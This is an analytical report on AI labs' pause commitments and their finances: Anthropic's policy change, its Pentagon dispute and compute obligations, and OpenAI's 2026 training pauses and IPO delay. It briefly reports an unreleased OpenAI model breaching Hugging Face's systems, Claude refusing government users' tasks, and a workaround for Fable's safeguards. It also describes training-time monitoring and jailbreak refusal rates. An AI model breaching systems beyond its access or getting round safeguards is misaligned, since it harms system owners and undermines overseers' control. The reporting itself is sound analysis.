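Two other explanations have good support. One is that Anthropic was approaching the thresholds at which its old policy would have become extremely demanding. The other is that Anthropic revised the policy because of what it had learned. Habryka had criticised the security requirements as unachievable, and Karnofsky objected to the policy before Anthropic had activated even ASL-3. Outsiders can only partly check the replacement. They can see whether Anthropic publishes its reports and meets its goals, but they no longer have a fixed point at which to expect it to stop. Chris Painter of METR warned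 that danger could therefore rise gradually without any single moment that triggers alarm.

Law and government pressure explain less of the decision to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic had put its legal duties into its separate Frontier Compliance Framework two months earlier. The Pentagon's ultimatum in the same week concerned limits on military use, and drafts of the new policy were already circulating.

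The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it expected that it would soon have to pause, losing a great deal for what it saw as little benefit. Investor-funded growth was part of the reason it had so much to lose, but there is no sign that investors asked for the change.

Anthropic has since shown that it can accept some delay. In November 2026, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz reports that he described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. Six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared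 the old rules might require. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Under the old policy, critics could have compared the delay with a written rule, but now Anthropic alone decides when a delay is necessary and how long it should last.

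## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a restriction kept against investors' wishes

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave the company three days to drop two other promises, which barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, despite Hegseth's threat to cut it off from defence work. Investors' views on the pause commitment are almost unknown, but reporters spoke to many investors during this dispute, so it is the best available test of investor pressure on the company.

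### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's rules for military work were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited the two disputed uses. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

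In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Under this pressure, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them and kept two, which it later became famous for keeping. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a general policy.

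According to *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. He objected to a company dictating terms on operational decisions. Hegseth likewise told Amodei that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it.

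Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A clause permitting all lawful uses would allow this. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help with research to improve them. Anthropic could therefore lift that restriction later without contradicting itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, agreed that the models were not ready and called both limits reasonable.

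Hegseth had threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. On 26 February he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand.

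### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own classified deal with the Pentagon the same day, and Altman said the deal prohibited the same two uses. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

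The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she made the block permanent on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access military systems through a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

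On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a narrower exclusion made under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that the military could not be certain Claude would work when needed. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a current overseas operation. The judges also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

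Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

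According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, officials will have a lawful way to make this kind of promise more expensive for other labs to keep. Congress may prevent this with a defence bill, described in *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), that would bar the government from designating a US company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

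### What investors wanted

The direct evidence of investor pressure comes mostly from Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March and based on seven unnamed sources. Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors were lobbying their own contacts in the Trump administration. The investors wanted above all to avoid a ban on Claude at every Pentagon contractor.

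Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, added that Jassy had declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. A day later Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, published interviews with six Anthropic investors, several of them on the record. Some investors objected to the restrictions, and others only to how Amodei had handled the Pentagon.

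| Investor | Reported view or action | Objection to the restrictions? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jassy declined to support Anthropic to Hegseth | Unknown | Two unnamed people, in Albergotti |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq | Contacted Anthropic, looked for a solution with other investors | None reported | Unnamed people, in Reuters |
| Several unnamed investors | Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated | No, to his style | Unnamed people, in Reuters |
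| J.D. Russell, Alpha Funds | Disliked the public argument; respected the limits but noted that US adversaries have fewer | Partly | Named, in Mathews |
| Jacques Tohme, Amerocap | Disagreed with Anthropic's position | Yes | Named, in Mathews |
| Patrick Hable, 3 Comma Capital | Anthropic did the right thing, even if it lost money | No | Named, in Mathews |

The investors who objected to the restrictions on the record run small firms and have little power over a company with more than 270 shareholders. The views of more powerful investors were reported only through anonymous sources, none of whom described a large investor asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Investors told Anthropic that they supported it and wanted a solution, which could have meant giving way but didn't have to. Even after the blacklisting, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here",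 according to Lin's order.

Investors' public silence is weak evidence too. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Amazon also belongs to a trade group that wrote to Hegseth on 4 March expressing concern about the designation. The letter did not name Anthropic or defend its restrictions, but the group later backed Anthropic in court.

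Allmind's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reports that Amodei publicly apologised for a staff memo connected with the dispute. Anthropic nevertheless kept the restrictions. This went against the wishes of a few investors who disliked its position, and perhaps of many more who wanted a quick settlement, but there is no evidence that Anthropic defied a demand from its main backers.

The designation could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth, which helps explain the investors' alarm. Spread over two years, the contract's maximum of $200 million came to about half a percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which had reached $19 billion by early March. But business customers supplied about 80% of revenue, and many of them also work for the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that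 Krishna Rao, the finance chief, told the court the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage in a lawsuit, but investors were worried about the same thing.

### The Series H round

On 28 May, three months after the deadline, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times its valuation in February. Iconiq co-led the round and Lightspeed took part. Both had looked for a way to end the dispute in March, and they invested more although Anthropic had kept the restriction. Amazon's $5 billion is weaker evidence, because it came from an earlier commitment.

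The investors could not assume that Anthropic would win in court. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and it heard the main arguments nine days before the announcement. But Lin's temporary order had already blocked the measures that threatened Anthropic's ordinary business, and run-rate revenue had grown to $47 billion, so an investor could want the shares despite disliking the restrictions.

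The round therefore shows that Anthropic could keep the restrictions and still raise a very large sum, but not whether the price would have been higher without the dispute. In October Anthropic was still warning prospective shareholders that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

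### Why this promise held

Ample funding and weak shareholders, two of the usual explanations, cannot explain why Anthropic kept this promise but dropped its pause commitment the same week. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and its main cloud investors had no votes. Its founders have since secured majority voting control on most matters. The money and the weak shareholders made it easier to refuse the Pentagon, but the company had the same money and the same leaders when it dropped the pause commitment.

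The costs differed much more. If Rao's estimate was right, keeping the restrictions put several billion dollars of revenue at risk, while a six-month pause from February could have cost about $30 billion in run-rate revenue. The pause would also have let rivals catch up with Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's ban took away customers but left Anthropic free to improve Claude.

Giving in would also have been unusually visible, because Hegseth had set a public deadline and everyone would have known within hours whether Anthropic had kept its word. The pause rule had no such deadline, and Anthropic rewrote it before any test result required a pause. Visibility helped protect the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, but even Anthropic could not easily tell whether the military obeyed them.

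Staff and customers would probably have punished a retreat. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to give in without alienating employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stance. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic reported a record day for new users. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Amodei. Google's staff had forced a similar decision in 2018, when their protests led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Anthropic's employees were far less united over the pause commitment, and some publicly defended the decision to drop it.

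Keeping the restrictions had a moderate cost (C) for Anthropic, while abandoning them would have brought a large, immediate loss (L), so C < L held. A company that cared only about its own interests might have made the same choice. But Anthropic had been refusing in private since the autumn, long before it could know that the public would reward it, which suggests that conviction also mattered.

Sincere belief may also explain part of the contrast with the pause, since Anthropic's leaders had come to believe that pausing alone would achieve little. But they could have made the same argument about refusing the Pentagon, because Hegseth had told them that other suppliers would accept his terms, and OpenAI signed a deal on the day of the deadline. Anthropic refused anyway. It seems to give much more weight to the argument that rivals will go ahead regardless when holding back would mean losing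 its place at the frontier.

That limits what the case can show about promises to slow down. A restriction on use applies to particular customers and purposes, and Anthropic could keep it while training larger models and selling them to everyone else. The company's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May. Hermle and Leicht's argument was about a lab that withholds a model its funders have paid for, which Anthropic did not do here.

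## Compute contracts and the cost of a pause

A lab that stops training its next model, or keeps a finished one off the market, still owes its computing suppliers. Anthropic's stock market filings show how much it owes and when payments are due, so readers can estimate how long the company could afford a pause. Some of its suppliers are also its investors, so they have an interest in both the payments and the share price.

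### When the investor is also the supplier

The best evidence on how these deals work comes from FTC staff, who used the agency's legal powers to obtain private documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. By January 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of this material, so readers often can't tell which lab accepted which term.

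The staff use the term "circular spending" for a lab's obligation to spend an investor's money on that investor's cloud. This arrangement may limit the investor's losses. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company invests $4 billion, the lab spends $3 billion of it on the company's cloud, and the service costs $2 billion to provide. If the lab then fails, the investor loses $4 billion on the shares but has made $1 billion on the computing.

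Besides equity and a share of revenue, some investors received exclusive or preferential treatment. The deals also left open the possibility of their buying the labs outright. In return, the labs got discounted computing. The staff also warned that investors might use the labs' private financial and usage data to develop competing products.

Several of the main terms the staff identified would affect a pause, though none is about pauses or safety tests. An investor with a share of revenue loses income when a launch is delayed. If it can also see the lab's usage and infrastructure plans, it would probably notice a slowdown before the public did. The lab could not easily move to a cheaper supplier, because its contracts may restrict this and software written for one company's chips may not run on another's.

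Guaranteed minimum payments protect the supplier's revenue during a pause, so the supplier has less reason to object to one, but the lab bears more of the cost.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

These are Anthropic's largest agreements for computing capacity, as Sean and Zinner describe them from the filings.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
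| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for extra capacity on Google's chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

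If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The SpaceXAI agreements are more flexible for both sides. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, could therefore withdraw capacity that was costing Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes the estimate for extra Google chips.

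Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with the company than it has committed to spend on compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned that quarter. The company told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

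Amodei acknowledged the danger at a conference in December 2025, explaining that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

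A pause could also hold up as much as $35 billion in conditional funding from Amazon and Google. Amazon's part depends on computing capacity, so Anthropic could stop training and still receive it if it kept taking delivery of new capacity. Google's part depends partly on revenue over the previous twelve months. That total would keep rising for three more quarters even if quarterly revenue stayed at its level from July to September 2026, because stronger quarters would replace weaker ones. The targets are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether that increase would meet them. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's money by the end of June.

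OpenAI's contracts are at least as large, but much less is public about them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tallies signed computing contracts and counts some at their maximum value, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of this and Microsoft for $250 billion. The tally lists none of OpenAI's contracts as non-cancellable, but nobody has disclosed the cancellation terms for most of them. The calculation below is therefore possible only for Anthropic.

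### How long the money would last

Mowshowitz estimated from the first version of the filing that Anthropic had roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, against $131 billion of cash and $16.8 billion of third-quarter revenue. These figures look alarming side by side, but they don't show whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because the payments stretch over almost two decades. For that one needs to know what the company owes each month:

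months of cash = cash ÷ (monthly outgoings − monthly revenue)

The two scenarios below use the amended filings. In one, revenue stops growing. In the other, it immediately falls by half because customers switch to rivals. Both rest on these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts on 30 September 2026 with $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, then raises and borrows nothing.
- It cancels no contracts, and its scheduled payments cover all the computing it needs.
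- The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion. Payments are even within the first year and within the 39 months after it.
- Other costs stay at about $5.7 billion a quarter. This is what remains of third-quarter operating costs after subtracting $9.9 billion for computing and a $2.0 billion donation charge that used no cash.

The third-quarter operating figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, rounded after the calculation.

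| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Monthly computing payments, first year | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Other monthly costs | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Monthly shortfall, first year | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Cash left after one year | 106 | 72 |
| Monthly computing payments after that | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Monthly shortfall after that | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Time until the cash runs out | About 30 months | About 20 months |

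How long Anthropic's cash lasts depends more on the payment schedule than on the total owed. If the company owed $800 billion in equal instalments through 2045, it would pay about $3.5 billion a month, and flat revenue would cover all its costs. If the first year's payments continued unchanged, the cash would last more than five years. The cash runs out much sooner in the table because the monthly computing bill rises by about two-thirds after the first year.

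A six-month pause looks affordable for Anthropic. It would use about $13 billion of the company's cash if revenue stayed flat and about $30 billion if revenue fell by half. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that any interruption would hit "a balance sheet with no slack", but it predates the public filings, which show plenty of slack for at least a year. In a pause lasting several years, which Karnofsky feared the old Responsible Scaling Policy might require, Anthropic would run out of money in the second or third year unless it raised more or changed its contracts.

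To cover the higher payments due from late 2027, Anthropic would need about $11.7 billion of revenue a month, roughly twice its monthly average in the third quarter. It could reach that level in two more quarters if revenue keeps growing as fast as it did from the second quarter to the third, when it rose 47%. But the company signed contracts that only make sense if it keeps growing quickly, so the main financial cost of a short pause is delayed growth.

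Shareholders would feel that delay first. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the research firm PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation makes sense only if its 2030 revenue is between $345 billion and $450 billion. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

Several of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of unused credit, and it raised much more through its stock market listing in November. Each additional $10 billion would cover about seven more weeks if revenue had stayed flat, or five if it had halved. Anthropic would also pay later if suppliers delivered late, as Microsoft has warned investors may happen with some of its rented capacity. The Broadcom notes, worth up to $42 billion, would postpone part of the bill too, though Rijo reports that Anthropic can't take the money in cash.

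Cancelling the SpaceXAI agreements would help most. If the payment schedule counts them in full, cancelling could roughly halve Anthropic's monthly shortfall after the first year in the flat-revenue scenario. But Anthropic would lose capacity it may need for customers.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. Payments could come due close together, and computing costs have been rising quickly. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives for the entire first half of the year. Lenders and investors might also offer a lab in trouble worse terms just when it needs their money.

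### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic has been forced to suspend models once. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable or the more restricted Mythos model. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours.

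The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The next day, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that Anthropic was expected to restore both models.

The reason for the order is less certain, because the government classified its evidence. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that companies had told senior officials about a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive was among those who raised it. The White House called the problem "very serious". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed a public account of it, thought the model was working as intended. If the report about Amazon is right, one of Anthropic's largest investors helped bring about a halt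 to its best models, the opposite of what people usually fear from investors, though Amazon's motives are unknown.

The suspension did no visible damage to Anthropic's finances. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed sharply from the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use. Nobody has separated the effect of the suspension from other causes. Its direct cost can't have been large. Losing all revenue for those 18 days, at the second quarter's average rate, would have cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion, or less than 2% of its cash. The suspension also didn't prevent the company from going public five months later.

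This fits the estimate that Anthropic can afford a short interruption, but it is a weak test. Few customers can have depended on Fable, which had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic could continue selling its older models. It had also just raised $65 billion. Customers knew that the government had imposed the suspension, but they might see a voluntary pause as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind or that its models were unsafe.

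The order also stopped the use of finished models, while the old pause commitment covered training as well. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that a proper safety pause would take effect before release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The suspension met neither condition, so it gives no evidence about whether Anthropic would choose to stop.

### What could make a pause cheaper

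If Anthropic stopped only training, it could keep selling its existing products, and revenue would probably stay steady at first. Even in the third quarter, when its models compared less well with rivals', revenue grew by almost half. An immediate fall of 50% is therefore a pessimistic assumption for a pause of a few months. Such a fall becomes more plausible the longer rivals keep releasing better models, because many customers can leave at short notice.

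Anthropic could also use the idle training capacity to serve customers. It might then need less computing under short-term commitments, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts.

If Anthropic paused, it might be able to rent out the computing capacity it no longer needed, and the high price of short-term computing suggests that it would find buyers. SpaceX already rents out capacity to Anthropic. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* describes an early version of their agreement, under which SpaceX kept enough data centre capacity to train its own models. But Anthropic rents most of its capacity from others and may need their permission to sublet it. The most likely buyers are other AI developers. If Anthropic had paused because AI was becoming dangerous, renting to a less careful lab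 would undermine the purpose of the pause by helping that lab train faster.

Using the capacity for safety research avoids that problem and might shorten the pause by getting the missing safeguards ready sooner. But it would bring in no revenue, so the bills in the table would stay the same.

Finally, suppliers can agree to change a contract. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and would lose both an investment and a major customer if it failed, so they have good reason to accept later or smaller payments. The contracts change often, but the change between Anthropic's filings of 26 October and 2 November increased its minimum commitment to Google, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. A company that had stopped growing would have less to offer in return for a reduction. In a pause of two or three years, Anthropic would probably need concessions from Google, which trains competing models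 and could gain customers for as long as the pause lasted.

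## OpenAI, August and September 2026: a postponed stock market listing

OpenAI suspended some of its training in the summer of 2026, so it faced some of the drawbacks of a pause. In September, Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety. If that was the real reason, OpenAI put off a huge sale of shares for the sake of safety, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that money weakens safety promises. But OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, before that summer's safety problems, and it kept seeking money from private investors.

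### From the filing to the postponement

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, which regulators can review before the public sees it. The company had not chosen a date for the listing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, it said a listing might be some way off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but it did not specify them.

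Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. Ma (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that a main consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which its shares had jumped, then quickly tumbled. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was also holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time.

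In July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first of its models to receive it.

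Between those two announcements, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. According to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026), Friar called the listing "another fundraise" and said that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. On 11 September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, telling Fortune that "everything happening with safety" made it an "ill-advised moment" for a listing.

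### What OpenAI paused

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI described the pauses in *Path to Astra* and, on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Work on hold | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | In stages, as each use met new security rules |
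| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's | After the breach | Two weeks later |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | 7 August | In stages, with much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Before 1 September | After 1 September |

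OpenAI continued some work on Astra, training at a smaller scale under tighter controls. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale that month as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, dates the GPT-6 release to September.

OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. But OpenAI both designed the safeguards and decided whether they were sufficient.

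The pauses were costly for OpenAI, which estimates that its new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Yet its revenue grew by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, when the pauses took place. Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI could evidently afford a short interruption, but that is little evidence of whether it could afford a pause of a year or more.

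It is less clear how much of this OpenAI did because of its written policy. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also requires OpenAI to reduce the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it raised the possibility of a Critical rating, and it paused the Astra work that did not meet them. It may therefore have complied without halting the whole project.

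The two-week pause in training followed the breach, before OpenAI had raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. The rating then led to tighter security and further delay. The threshold therefore affected OpenAI's decisions, but the breach prompted the clearest stop in training.

### The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also decided in August to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki and colleagues briefed reporters on the changes, and the company stressed that they were more than a reaction to the breach.

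OpenAI rated and released a Critical model before updating the framework, contrary to what it had expected in 2025, and it does not appear to have published a version 3 by early December. The closest document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how OpenAI contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them against misuse after release, but it does not replace the framework.

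The practices OpenAI announced in August go further than version 2 in at least one respect, because the new monitoring during training also covers models rated below Critical. It applies to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

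Unlike many safety promises, this rule has a clear scope, trigger and consequence. Its weakness is that OpenAI could change it without revising the framework, because OpenAI describes it as part of its "current implementation". On 18 August, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment (that its models behave as intended) before going ahead with its largest training run, but it did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later.

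The new framework would be stronger than the old one if it turned the monitoring and the 30-minute rule into commitments, and weaker if it dropped the duty to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI may well publish it close to its listing, and a simple count of policy changes near funding events would then include it. But OpenAI announced the rewrite in response to more capable models, months before the listing it now expects.

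A dispute over staffing links the listing to safety more directly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July as part of streamlining before an IPO. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and OpenAI denied it the next day, insisting that the team still existed. The company did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. If the newspaper is right about the motive, preparations for a listing changed how OpenAI organises its safety work, though not its public promises.

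### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, the day Fortune published Altman's interview, Amodei called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he suggested to Fortune that the leading labs might be close to a pact. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei's call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

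The three men spoke at a time of public alarm, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. A lab gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, and a joint slowdown would stop rivals from taking its customers. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks before Altman's interview. Amodei's promise of access is a more credible signal, because a careless lab would risk more by letting evaluators see its work from the inside.

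In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported using both joint action by labs and government measures to control the pace of development. It said it would publish concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

OpenAI's pauses in the summer did not depend on a pact, and Anthropic later delayed training by at least six weeks without one. A lab can evidently stop alone for a few weeks despite competition, even if its leaders think a pause of several years would be futile.

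### Was safety the reason for the delay?

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the 2027 date had been circulating for months, with at least three explanations: valuation, readiness and then safety. Stan adds that the safety explanation could still be true. The summer's incidents cannot have given OpenAI the idea of waiting, but they may have turned a likely delay into a firm one. Friar's "or sooner" had left a 2026 listing open. OpenAI might still have had time to list that year, since Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and listed less than four weeks later.

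Altman argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If he meant it, the head of a frontier lab believes that public investors could make safety decisions harder. That supports the claim that financing affects safety decisions, but Altman named no decision that a listing would have blocked, and OpenAI's agreement with California already bars its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety matters. Anthropic disclosed its training delay soon after its listing, so going public does not rule out a short pause.

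OpenAI could postpone its listing because private capital was plentiful, but that does not explain why it wanted to. In September the company proposed to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). People familiar with the plan called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). This limits what the postponement shows, since Altman delayed the listing while his company sought money privately.

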